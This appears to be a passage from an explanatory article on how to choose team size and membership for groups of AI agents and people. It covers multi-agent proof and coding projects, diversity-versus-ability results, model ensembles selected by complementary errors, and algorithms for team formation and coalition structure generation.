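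Bug hunters hardly depend on one another's work. Group size mattered much more when the same researchers had 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game together for 12 hours. With two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that were merged into the shared program fell steeply as the team grew. Eighty Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model, both shared files and merged most of its changes. The games were poor in every case. Even two agents can be too many for a coding task. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reported on pairs that did worse than one model alone.

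### Large teams and mathematical proofs

The parts of a mathematical proof also depend on one another, but some of the largest teams of 2026 worked on proofs successfully. In September, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of its agents had written in 11 days. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Their first attempts had failed because they lost track of the state of the project.

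They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab of two of the platform's designers, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and the others could look up which ones were ready to work on.

Proofs are easy to divide among agents because each piece has an exact statement. An agent can use a theorem without reading its proof, or even before anyone has proved it, whereas a programmer often has to know how a colleague's code works. Lean also rejects a wrong proof as soon as an agent submits it. A mistake therefore wastes that agent's time but doesn't spread to the rest of the project.

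In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, one of which led the other 999. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the agents took 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens as the original team. They were about nine times as fast with at least ten times as many agents, but much else had changed. They used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project. They worked without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction, and shared their progress through an ordinary database. In earlier trials on a single shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

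Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a still longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which originally took around a hundred mathematicians about 15,000 pages. The company's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the plan the agents started from and counts 100 milestones in the project.

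Some software can be divided and checked in a similar way. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. For $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that passed the demanding test of compiling the Linux operating system.

None of these projects compared its team with a single agent on the same budget, so they don't show that a team was necessary for the quality of the result. The argument for a team here is that it saves time. The thousand agents wrote about 2 billion tokens, which would take one agent about 230 days at 100 tokens per second.

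### How the best size varies

Few experiments have varied group size while keeping everything else the same. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and their formula predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning in teams of more than three or four. Their test with up to nine agents gave less clear results. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five in a centralised team.

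Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents write eight web applications, and found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. This doesn't show that eight is the best size, because total token use rose with every increase in team size and the researchers did not compare the quality of the applications at different sizes. Adding agents that do very little can also lower the average per agent.

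Larger groups have other problems when their members have to reach a decision together. They tend to lose more of their best member's expertise in discussion, and a smaller share of members may take part when those members serve different people.

### A procedure for deciding

1. Give one good agent a sample of the real tasks, with the whole budget that a group would have. If the results are good enough and arrive in time, there is no need for a group. A success rate above 45% is a reason to doubt that a group would help, but not a reason to skip the comparison.
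2. Decide whether the group should save time, improve quality or cover more ground, and judge it by that measure.
3. List the parts of the job and which of them depend on others. To save time, divide the total work by the longest chain of dependent parts, which gives roughly the largest useful group. A job with 20 hours of work and a chain of 10 hours has room for two agents. If nobody can list the parts yet, let one agent start alone.
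4. Find out whether a test, a proof checker or a reviewer can check each part separately. If not, keep the group small, because members will build on one another's mistakes.
5. Compare the time that another agent would save with what it would cost. By Amdahl's law, adding one agent to a group of s saves T × p / (s(s + 1)) hours, where T is the time that one agent needs for the whole job. In the ten-hour job with nine hours of divisible work, a fifth agent saves 27 minutes and a sixth saves 18. If an hour is worth $50 and each extra agent adds $20 in costs, the fifth is worth $22.50 and pays for itself, but the sixth is worth only $15.
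6. Try a group of two or three with preassigned parts, and enlarge it for as long as the gain justifies the cost. Run each size several times, and compare it with the same number of agents working separately on the same budget, in case the communication adds nothing.
7. Repeat the first step when a better model becomes available, since one agent may then be enough.

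## Choosing members who complement one another

The easiest way to form a group is to test each candidate alone and take the highest scorers. With 100 candidates, this requires 100 tests instead of one for every possible team. This method picked the worst pair in the quiz with Ana, Ben and Chloe, but for some other tasks it picks the best team or one that is nearly as good.

### When individual scores are enough

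Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, worked out the limits of this method. In their model, a test is any rule that scores each candidate without regard to the others, and the team is the k candidates with the highest scores.

If a team's output is the sum of its members' outputs, as in picking fruit, the best team of k people is the k fastest pickers, regardless of their other traits.

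In a contest, the members work separately and only the best result counts. A company might ask three designers for a logo and use one. Suppose steady designers always produce a logo worth 10, while erratic ones produce a logo worth 90 one time in ten and a worthless one otherwise. The steady designers average 10 and the erratic ones 9, so a selector who ranks by average hires three steady designers and gets a logo worth 10. Three erratic designers have a 27% chance of producing at least one logo worth 90, so their best is worth 24.4 on average. In the worst case, ranking by average gives a team of k members that is only 1/k as good as the best team of that size.

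A different test does much better in contests. It scores a candidate X by the best result to expect from k independent attempts:

f(X) = E[max(X₁, …, Xₖ)]

With k = 3, the erratic designers score 24.4 and the steady ones 10. Kleinberg and Raghu describe this as measuring potential instead of performance. The test doesn't always find the best team. Here, two erratic designers and a steady one would average 25.2, because the team can use the steady designer's logo if both erratic ones do badly. But the best team is never more than 30 times as good as the one the test picks, however large the team. A factor of 30 is a weak guarantee for an employer, but unlike the factor of k, it doesn't grow with the team.

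No test can guarantee a factor below 9/8, because a test has to rank candidates before their teammates are known. Whether a steady candidate or a risky one is the better addition can depend on who else is on the team.

For two other kinds of task, no test works even roughly. In one, the team's value is the number of different things its members know. For example, a pool might consist of many families of six candidates, where each family has its own six facts and each member knows a different five of them. Five candidates from one family know 6 facts between them, while five from different families know 25. Every candidate knows five facts, so a test must rank them on some other basis, and for any basis there is a pool in which the five top scorers all come from the same family.

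In the other kind of task, a team's value is the number of pairs in it who work well together. Five people from one circle of friends make ten such pairs, while five from five different circles make none. Again, every test picks a bad team from some pool, because you can't tell from one person's score who their friends are.

### Teams with the same scores

Majority votes also depend on how the members' abilities overlap. Suppose teams of three vote on ten problems:

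| Team | Problems each member solves | Average score | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1–7; 1–7; 1–7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Well matched | 1–7; 1–4, 8 and 9; 5–10 | 6.3 | 9 | 10 |
| Badly matched | 1–7; 1–5 and 8; 1–5 and 9 | 6.3 | 5 | 9 |

The last two teams have members with the same individual scores (7, 6 and 6), but one team scores 9 and the other 5. A selector who sees only the individual scores can't tell these two teams apart, and would choose the identical team over both.

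When three members vote, the group gets a problem right if two of them answer correctly, and a third correct answer adds nothing. The identical members have 21 correct answers between them, but all three solve the same seven problems, so the group gets only seven right. The well-matched members have only 19 correct answers, but the group gets nine problems right because two correct answers fall on each of nine problems, with one left over. The badly matched members also have 19, but 15 of those are on the first five problems, which all three solve. The other four are on problems that only one member solves, and the other two outvote that member, so the group gets only five right.

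The badly matched team's coverage is higher than the identical team's, so it would do better if someone could recognise the correct answers.

### The claim that diversity beats ability

Hong and Page (2004) make the best-known argument for choosing members who differ, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They use "diversity" to mean differences in how members solve problems, not differences in age or background.

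In one simulation, ten agents chosen at random did better as a group than the ten that did best alone. The agents look for the highest value among 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value. Each agent has an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which makes 6,840 possible agents. An agent with the list 12, 4, 13 looks 12 points ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries 4, then 13, and repeats the list until none of its steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each agent continues from where the last one got stuck.

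The likely reason is that the best agents were too similar. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced the result and listed the agents from one run. The ten best agents used only 10 of the 20 step lengths between them, while the ten random agents used 19. Three of the ten best had the same steps in a different order.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, breaks down into its assumptions. The main ones are:

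- All agents agree on how good each solution is, and one solution is the best.
- No agent ever replaces a solution with a worse one.
- Every agent has some starting point from which it fails to reach the best solution.
- From any solution except the best, at least one agent in the pool can move on.
- One agent has the highest average performance.
- The pool contains unlimited copies of every agent.

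Under these conditions, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N ≥ N₁, such that N₁ randomly drawn agents do better than the best N₁ agents from a random draw of N.

Thompson explains the proof with dice. A selector draws a random group from six different agents by rolling a die fifty times. The group almost certainly includes all six agents, who together always reach the best solution. The selector then rolls 10,000 times and keeps the fifty best agents. These are almost certainly fifty copies of the best agent, and they get stuck wherever a single copy does. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with one of its members. Page had advised employers hiring 200 people from thousands to keep the theorem in mind, but an employer can hire each applicant only once.

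Thompson also found that the theorem fails if two solutions can be equally good, because agents may then move back and forth between them without getting any closer to the best one. Adding the assumption that no two solutions have the same value fixes this error.

Romaniega gives a small example that meets all the conditions. There are four solutions, from a (the worst) to d (the best), and three agents. The table lists the solution each agent reaches from each starting point:

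| Start | Value | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.5 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Agent 1 moves from a to b and gets stuck. Agent 2 can move from b to c, and Agent 1 can reach d from there. Agent 3 has the same average as Agent 2 and also differs from Agent 1, but it can't help Agent 1 because Agent 1 can already make every move it can. Romaniega concludes that the theorem depends on having an agent who can succeed where the others fail, and that difference alone is not enough. This is a fair criticism of the slogan "diversity trumps ability", but it supports choosing members who complement one another.

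The theorem doesn't explain the simulation, in which all the agents in the pool can get stuck at the same point. Thompson attributed the random groups' success to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she built groups with the greatest possible diversity, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

That test depends on how one measures diversity. Hong and Page's measure compares two lists position by position, so (10, 6, 17) and (17, 10, 6) count as completely different although they contain the same steps. In Thompson's run, the ten best agents scored 120 on this measure and the random ten 131, out of a possible 135. The groups differ far more clearly in the number of different steps they contain, which was 10 for the best agents and 19 for the random ones. A group can reach the maximum of 135 with only ten different steps, so Thompson's test does not rule out that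 a variety of steps made the random groups successful. Singer defended the original interpretation in a reply, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019).

Later work showed that the result depends on the problem. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues traced it to the random values. When nearby points have unrelated values, an agent that does well on one circle has no skill that carries over to another, so calling it an expert is misleading. When the values changed more smoothly from point to point, groups of the best performers won, but diverse groups regained the lead when there were more possible steps to choose from. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. Romaniega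 proved a theorem that ability beats diversity once the copies are removed and some other assumptions are made more realistic.

Research on actual groups suggests that, as a rough guide, diversity matters more when a group estimates a quantity and ability matters more for hard technical or mathematical problems, according to the introduction to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a 2012 simulation study. Averaging people's estimates cancels out errors in opposite directions, whereas people who can't solve a hard proof individually usually have nothing to combine.

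### Teams that vote on moves in Go

In *Multi-agent Team Formation: Diversity Beats Strength?* (2013), Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe compared a team of different programs that vote repeatedly with a team of copies of the strongest program. They found that the mixed team can do better only if at least one member is more likely than the strongest program to choose the best action in at least one situation. A program that is weaker overall can meet this condition if it is better at endgames, for example.

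The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The badly matched team in the voting example meets it, because two of its members solve problems that the strongest member can't, but still scores only 5.

In tests using the board game Go, teams of programs voted on each move. A second paper, *Give a Hard Problem to a Diverse Team* (2014), found that mixed teams gain an advantage over copies of a single program as the number of possible moves grows. The mixed team improved on larger boards and eventually overtook the copies. When there are many bad moves, different programs tend to make different mistakes, so the right move can win with only a few votes, while copies tend to vote for the same wrong move.

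### Learning which pairs work well

In these voting models, members influence the result only through their answers. In many jobs, two people also help or hinder each other, and testing them individually can't measure that. Liemhetcharat and Veloso's *Modeling and Learning Synergy for Team Formation with Heterogeneous Agents* (2012) presents a way to learn these effects from a limited number of trials.

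Their model is a network called a synergy graph. Each agent has a capability C, and two agents work better together the fewer links there are between them. The value of a pair is

S(a, b) = φ(d) × (Cₐ + C_b)

where d is the number of links on the shortest path between them and φ is a function that shrinks as d grows. The value of a larger team is the average over all its pairs. Suppose that Pia and Quinn each have a capability of 10 and Rosa has 6, that Rosa has a direct link to each of the others, and that φ(d) is 1/d. Pia and Quinn are two links apart, so their value as a pair is 20/2 = 10. Pia and Rosa are worth 16, although Rosa is the least capable of the three. Since performance varies from day to day, the full model gives each agent a probability distribution instead of a fixed capability.

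A program learns the graph from the results of pairs and trios of agents. It starts with a candidate graph, calculates the capabilities that best fit the results, then adds or removes a link and checks whether the fit improves. Twenty agents can form only 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, so testing these takes far fewer trials than testing every possible group.

The savings come from strong assumptions. If Rosa works well with both Pia and Quinn, the model can't represent Pia and Quinn working terribly together, because they are at most two links apart. Averaging over pairs also fails for jobs that need three specialists at once. If a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse can operate only as a trio, the model would wrongly predict that the trio is worthless because every pair is.

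### Copies of the same model

Teams of language-model agents are often copies of one model, because that is easiest to set up. Anthropic has described several cases of such copies behaving alike. In an early version of its experiment with a fantasy game, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them named their separate versions of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When researchers asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

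The similarity can also do harm when agents aren't voting. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players gain by cooperating but are tempted to betray each other, all the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which cut everyone's rewards. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with job requests. In one run they made 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117.

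Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies. Choosing models from different companies probably helps only somewhat. In a public collection of 57,477 comparisons of chatbot answers, people judged the two answers equally good 34.9% of the time when the models came from the same family and 28.8% of the time when they came from different families.

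Different instructions can also make copies of one model differ. In *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), copies of one model imitated famous investors. For each of eight American stocks, a recruiting agent picked six investors to suit the stock, using statistics that described how it moved but not whether it had risen or fallen. Each investor then independently advised every day whether to buy, sell or hold. Over 2025 these panels returned 16.1% on average, compared with 7.2% for a fixed panel of the six investors the recruiter chose most often. Panels that the recruiter picked from the stock's name alone did no better than the fixed one.

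This is weak evidence that the recruiter chose well. The panels shared most of their members, so the difference between them came from one or two seats per stock, and most of it arose on a few stocks in the first half of the year. Simply holding the stocks returned 21.3%, though with larger losses along the way. A single agent from earlier research also returned 18.6% when it started without the trading history its designers had recommended.

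### Choosing language models by their mistakes

With language models, a selector can measure complementarity directly by giving all the candidates the same questions. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, developed a method called C²-MAS that does this for multiple-choice questions. It works as follows:

1. Each model answers a set of practice questions. The program records its accuracy and the probability it gives to each option.
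2. For each pair of models, the program measures whether they tend to fail on the same questions.
3. It also measures how much their probabilities differ. Two models that both get a question wrong do less damage if they favour different wrong answers, since their votes then don't add up.
4. It starts a team with one model and keeps adding the model that raises the team's total score most. It repeats this with every model as the starting point, and keeps the best team it finds.

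The second step uses a statistic called Yule's Q:

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

N₁₁ is the number of questions both models get right, N₀₀ is the number both get wrong, and the other two are the numbers that only one model gets right. Q is 1 when one model never succeeds where the other fails, and negative when they tend to fail on different questions. In the voting example, the average Q is 1 for the identical team, 0.74 for the badly matched team and −0.73 for the well-matched one. The best team therefore has the lowest average Q, but the badly matched team also has a lower average Q than the identical team, which does better in a vote.

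Teng and colleagues therefore give accuracy the most weight. They put the three measures on a common scale, then multiply the measure of separate errors by 0.13 and the measure of differing probabilities by 0.05.

They used the method to choose teams of three from 11 small models that anyone can download. The table gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks, with a program that had learned from the practice questions how to combine the three models' answers:

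| How the team was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 71.94% |
| By accuracy alone | 74.72% |
| By C²-MAS | 75.52% |

Choosing accurate models gained 2.8 percentage points, and also considering how well they complemented one another gained another 0.8. Both methods chose the same team on four of the seven benchmarks. On the other three, C²-MAS gained 1.9 points on average. It gained only 0.3 points on six further benchmarks, and 0.2 on the original seven when a simple fixed formula combined the answers.

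The gain is real but small. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 79.1% alone on the same seven benchmarks, so a user who could afford a stronger model would have gained more by using it. The step-by-step search would matter for a larger pool, but it was unnecessary for 11 models, which can form only 165 teams of three. A computer could have scored every team.

Teng and colleagues found that the most accurate models were often the most alike, as in Hong and Page's simulation. Somewhat weaker models had more distinctive errors, and C²-MAS improved results by replacing one of the strong but redundant models with one of these weaker ones.

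### Whether the team can use its differences

A team benefits from a member's unusual answer only if someone picks that answer when it is right. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, describe this with a simple formula. Let M be the average quality of the members' answers and O the average quality of the best answer among them. The quality of the team's final answer is then

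Q = sO + (1 − s)M

where s measures how well the team selects. It is 0 for a random choice and 1 for a perfect one. A mixed team beats copies of the best model, whose quality is B, when s exceeds

s* = (B − M) / (O − M)

In the voting example, B is 7. The well-matched team has an M of 6.3 and an O of 10, so it needs an s of only 0.18 to reach B. The vote scores 9, an s of 0.73. The badly matched team needs an s of 0.25, but the vote does worse than a random choice, with an s of −0.5. The same voting rule works well for one team and badly for the other, so a selector can't measure s once and use it for every team.

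Maryanskyy and colleagues tested five combinations of a team and a way of deciding, on 42 tasks that ranged from programming to fiction. For each task, judges compared the team's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means that the two were equally good:

| Team | How it decided | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Three judges chose | 0.93 | 0.73 |
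| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three judges chose | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Three judges chose | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The members voted | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A model merged the answers | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The same mixed team did well when judges chose the best answer. It did no better than Claude Opus alone when the members voted, and much worse when another model blended the three answers into one. Three copies of Claude Opus gained almost nothing, even when judges chose among their answers. Independent judges rated all of the copies' answers as ties.

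The original win rates are too high because the judges that chose the answers also graded them. With two independent judges, the mixed team's lead over an even result fell from 0.31 to 0.11. The original judges also disagreed. DeepSeek, the only judge unrelated to the teams' models, rated the three copies slightly higher (0.62) than the mixed team (0.60).

Another problem is that the experiment compared every team with Claude Opus but never with GPT-5.4 or Gemini alone. If the judges preferred GPT-5.4's answers, they could have produced the same result by choosing them every time, and a user would do as well with GPT-5.4 alone. The comparison between ways of deciding is more reliable because the members stayed the same. It suggests that choosing one answer works better than blending several, at least for a single round of work.

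Most surprisingly, the team that replaced GPT-5.4 with the cheap and much weaker Claude Haiku did best, at 40% of the cost. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognise. They had not planned this comparison, and the swap changed which companies' models were on the team as well as the members' ability. A selector could test the explanation cheaply by keeping the two strong models and trying several weak ones as the third member.

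## Searching a large pool for good groups

A program that picks one team of four from a class of 24 students has 10,626 teams to choose from. Dividing the whole class into six teams of four is a much bigger problem, with about 4.5 trillion possible arrangements, because a student placed in one team is unavailable to the others. Boyce-Jacino and Harrington distinguish a third task, replacing one member of an existing team. That search is short because the program can try each candidate in turn.

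The methods below all start from a value function, v, that someone has already estimated.

### Picking one team from a network

Lappas and colleagues looked for a team that has every skill a task requires and whose members can communicate easily. In their example, a manager needs people who know algorithms, software engineering, distributed systems and web programming, and has five candidates:

| Candidate | Skills |
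|---|---|
| A | Algorithms |
| B | Web programming |
| C | Software engineering, distributed systems |
| D | Software engineering |
| E | Software engineering, distributed systems, web programming |

The smallest team with all four skills is A and E. But in the example's social network, A and E can't work together, so A, B and C make a better team.

The network gives each link a length, which is shorter for people who communicate easily. The distance between two people is the length of the shortest path between them, which may run through others. Lappas and colleagues tried two measures of a team's communication cost. One is the team's diameter, the distance between the two members who are farthest apart. The other is the smallest total length of links needed to connect all the members. Adding a member in the middle of the network may leave the diameter unchanged but usually increases the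 total length, so the second measure favours smaller teams.

Finding the best team by either measure is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the pool grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A greedy method takes the step that looks best at each point and never undoes it. The simplest one here repeatedly adds the person who has the most skills that the team still lacks. For a task with 20 skills, it is guaranteed to pick no more than about 3.6 times as many people as necessary. But it ignores the network, so in the example it would pick E first and then A, the two people who can't work together.

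Lappas and colleagues' own method for the diameter, RarestFirst, works as follows:

1. Find the required skill that the fewest candidates have.
2. For each candidate with that skill, find the nearest person with each of the other skills, and note the distance to the farthest of these people.
3. Choose the candidate for whom that distance is smallest. The team consists of this candidate, those nearest people and anyone on the paths between them.

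In the example, the method starts from A, the only one who knows algorithms.

The resulting team's diameter is at most twice the smallest possible diameter, D. The best team must include someone with the rarest skill, and that person is within D of someone with each of the other required skills. RarestFirst therefore finds a candidate who is within D of the nearest person with each of those skills. Any two members can reach each other through that candidate, so they are at most 2D apart.

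The researchers tested their methods on 5,508 computer scientists. A scientist's skills were the words that appeared in the titles of at least two of their papers, and joint papers linked the scientists to one another. RarestFirst found teams with much smaller diameters than a greedy method that weighed each newcomer's skills against the added communication cost. The greedy method that ignored the network found the smallest teams, but their members were often unconnected.

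They also searched for teams that could write ten famous papers, using the words in each title as the required skills. For Brin and Page's paper on the search engine that became Google, RarestFirst selected seven people, none of them Brin or Page. For other papers, it selected some of the actual authors, which the researchers took as a sign that it works. This is weak evidence, because the data on authors' skills and links came from a collection that included the famous papers.

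### When greedy search is reliable

Greedy search also works well for many tasks without a network if v has diminishing returns, meaning that a newcomer never adds more to a group than they would add to any smaller part of it. Mathematicians call such functions submodular. Coverage is submodular. In the quiz with Ana, Ben and Chloe, Ben adds six questions to an empty team but none to a team that includes Ana.

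Suppose the only constraint is a maximum of k members, and v starts at zero, never falls when someone joins, and has diminishing returns. A program that keeps adding the person who raises v most will then reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. At any step, adding all k members of the best group would close the gap between the current value and the best one. Because returns diminish, at least one of those members would close at least 1/k of the gap alone, so each step leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of it. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

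Picking five people from a hundred this way requires computing v 490 times instead of 75 million. It also works when the pool contains families of candidates who know nearly the same facts, where choosing by individual test scores fails. After the first choice, another member of the same family would add only one new fact and an outsider would add five, so the program picks the outsider.

Ahmed, Dickerson and Fuge (2020), in *Forming Diverse Teams from Sequentially Arriving People*, built diminishing returns into the score itself. They sort people into clusters, for example by type of expertise, and give each person i a quality wᵢ. A team's score is

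f(S) = Σ √(sum of wᵢ over the team's members in cluster k)

where the outer sum runs over the clusters. A first member with a quality of 9 gives the team a score of 3. A second member of the same cluster and quality would raise it to √18, or 4.2, while someone from another cluster with a quality of only 4 would raise it to 5. The program therefore prefers the weaker but different candidate.

Maximising this score over several teams is NP-hard even when all the candidates are known in advance. Ahmed and colleagues used a greedy method for the harder case in which people arrive one at a time and a firm must place or reject each immediately. In their tests, the method often came close to the best possible score. But the square root determines how much quality the program gives up for variety, and they chose it partly because it had worked well for summarising documents. An employer would need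 separate evidence that the square root suits teams.

The 63% guarantee disappears when people are valuable only in combination. In the online shop that needs both a database and a web page, neither programmer adds anything alone, so a greedy program may pick neither. Starting the search from every possible pair would solve this case, but not one in which three specialists are useful only together.

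### Dividing everyone into groups

A school has to place every student in a group, and a rescue service may want to use all its staff. Game theorists call a division of the whole pool into groups a "coalition structure", and they call the search for the best division "coalition structure generation". The usual aim is to maximise the sum of the groups' values. This assumes that a group's value doesn't depend on how everyone else is divided, which may be false if the groups compete for the same equipment.

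*Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1999) points out that some cases need no search. If merging two groups always helps, everyone should be in one group, and if it always hurts, everyone should work alone. The problem is difficult when some mergers help and others hurt.

Twenty agents can form about a million groups but 51.7 trillion divisions. A method called dynamic programming avoids going through the divisions by working out the best way to divide each group, from the smallest to the largest. For a group S, it calculates

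f(S) = the larger of v(S) and the best f(A) + f(B)

where A and B are any two parts that together make up S. Here is the calculation for three agents:

| Group | v, if it stays together | Best split | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3 | none | 3 |
| {2} | 2 | none | 2 |
| {3} | 2 | none | 2 |
| {1,2} | 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 6 |
| {1,3} | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| {2,3} | 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 |
| {1,2,3} | 8 | {1} and {2,3}: 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 |

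The other two splits of the full group give 2 + 5 = 7 and 2 + 6 = 8, so the best division is {1},{2,3}, worth 9. This calculation doesn't show whether agent 1 would accept working alone.

The running time grows as 3ⁿ, because in each comparison every agent is in A, in B or outside the group. For 20 agents, this is about 3.5 billion combinations, far fewer than the 51.7 trillion divisions. But each additional agent triples the work, and the program produces no answer until it has finished.

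Sandholm and colleagues asked how little a program could search and still guarantee something about the result. Their method checks the full group of n members and every division of it into two groups, which makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions in all. If no group has a negative value, the best of these divisions is worth at least 1/n of the optimum. This is because every possible group appears in one of them, so the best is worth at least as much as the most valuable group. The optimal division contains at most n groups, so it is worth at most n times as much as the most valuable group.

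For 20 agents, the search covers about 0.000001% of all divisions and guarantees at least 5% of the optimum. Checking one more division, in which everyone works alone, raises the guarantee to 10%. Sandholm and colleagues also proved that no other search of 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions or fewer can guarantee any share of the optimum. The actual result is often much better than the guarantee. In the three-agent example, the four divisions checked include the best one.

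### How far exact methods reach

*An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2014; first published in a journal in 2009) sorts the possible ways to divide agents into groups by the sizes of the groups. Four agents, for example, have five size patterns: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. For each group in a pattern, the program takes the highest value of any group of that size, then adds these values together. No division with that pattern can be worth more than this total, so the program can skip every pattern whose total is no higher than the value of a division it has already found.

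In the three-agent example, the most valuable groups of one, two and three agents are worth 3, 6 and 8. The upper limits are therefore 8 for the full group, 9 for the pattern 2+1 and 9 for 1+1+1. Once the program has found {1},{2,3}, worth 9, it can stop without calculating the value of everyone working alone.

With 27 agents, Rahwan and colleagues' program took 0.175% as long as the fastest earlier method. It can also stop early with a useful answer. After only reading the list of values, it could usually guarantee at least 40% of the optimum. In the worst case, however, no pattern is clearly inferior, so the program has to go through nearly all the divisions.

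The fastest exact methods are now hybrids that run both approaches at once. Searching by size pattern solves easy problems quickly, and dynamic programming limits the time spent on hard ones. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) presents one such hybrid, SMART. Its dynamic programming part needs to examine how to split groups of only certain sizes. For ten agents, one process examines groups of 2, 4, 6 and 10, another examines groups of 2, 8 and 10, and together they cover every size pattern.

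This part took 1.7 seconds for 20 agents, 205 seconds for 24 and 56 minutes for 27. If the time keeps roughly tripling with each added agent, 30 agents would take about a day and 40 about 170 years.

*Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, November 2026) presented a newer method, SEFAR, which automatically chooses the group sizes for each process. For 22 agents, it took at most 7.9 seconds, about a third less than the 12.3 seconds for SMART's dynamic programming part, but its worst-case time still grows as 3ⁿ. A method that Björklund, Husfeldt and Koivisto published in 2009 needs only about 2ⁿ steps in theory, but in practice its time has grown more like 6ⁿ.

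Hybrid algorithms can handle 30 to 40 agents when the groups' values let them skip most of the patterns. Even then, they need a value for every possible group, and 30 agents can form more than a billion groups. If each value requires a trial of a real team, measuring the values will take far longer than the search.

Limiting group size reduces the number of possible groups. Thirty students can form only 4,060 groups of three, so a program could easily store the value of every group. But there are still about a quintillion ways to divide the class into groups of three.

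### Larger pools

With hundreds of agents, programs generally don't try to prove that a solution is the best. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program, SALDAE, which starts from some division of the pool and improves it by splitting and merging groups. It keeps a list of promising divisions to return to when it gets stuck. Whenever it finds a new best division, it also checks a series of divisions between the old best and the new one. It runs several searches in parallel from different starting points.

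SALDAE can handle thousands of agents, but its results could be compared with the true optimum only for pools of up to 20. For one type of randomly generated values, it found the optimum 91% of the time, while two earlier methods found it 7% and 5% of the time. For large pools, the tests showed only that it usually did better than other approximate methods.

Another approach is to assume that the groups' values follow a known pattern. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) shows that if the values come from a simple random model, some methods very probably get close to the optimum without an exponential amount of work. Real groups may not fit that model, because their values depend on overlapping skills and on who gets on with whom.

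All these methods need one program with access to every value. Shehory and Kraus (1998), in *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation*, instead let the agents do the calculation. The agents share the work of evaluating possible groups for the tasks, form the best group they have found, assign it a task, and repeat the process with the remaining agents. Limiting the groups' size keeps the calculation manageable. A hundred agents can form about 10³⁰ groups, but only 166,750 have three members or fewer.

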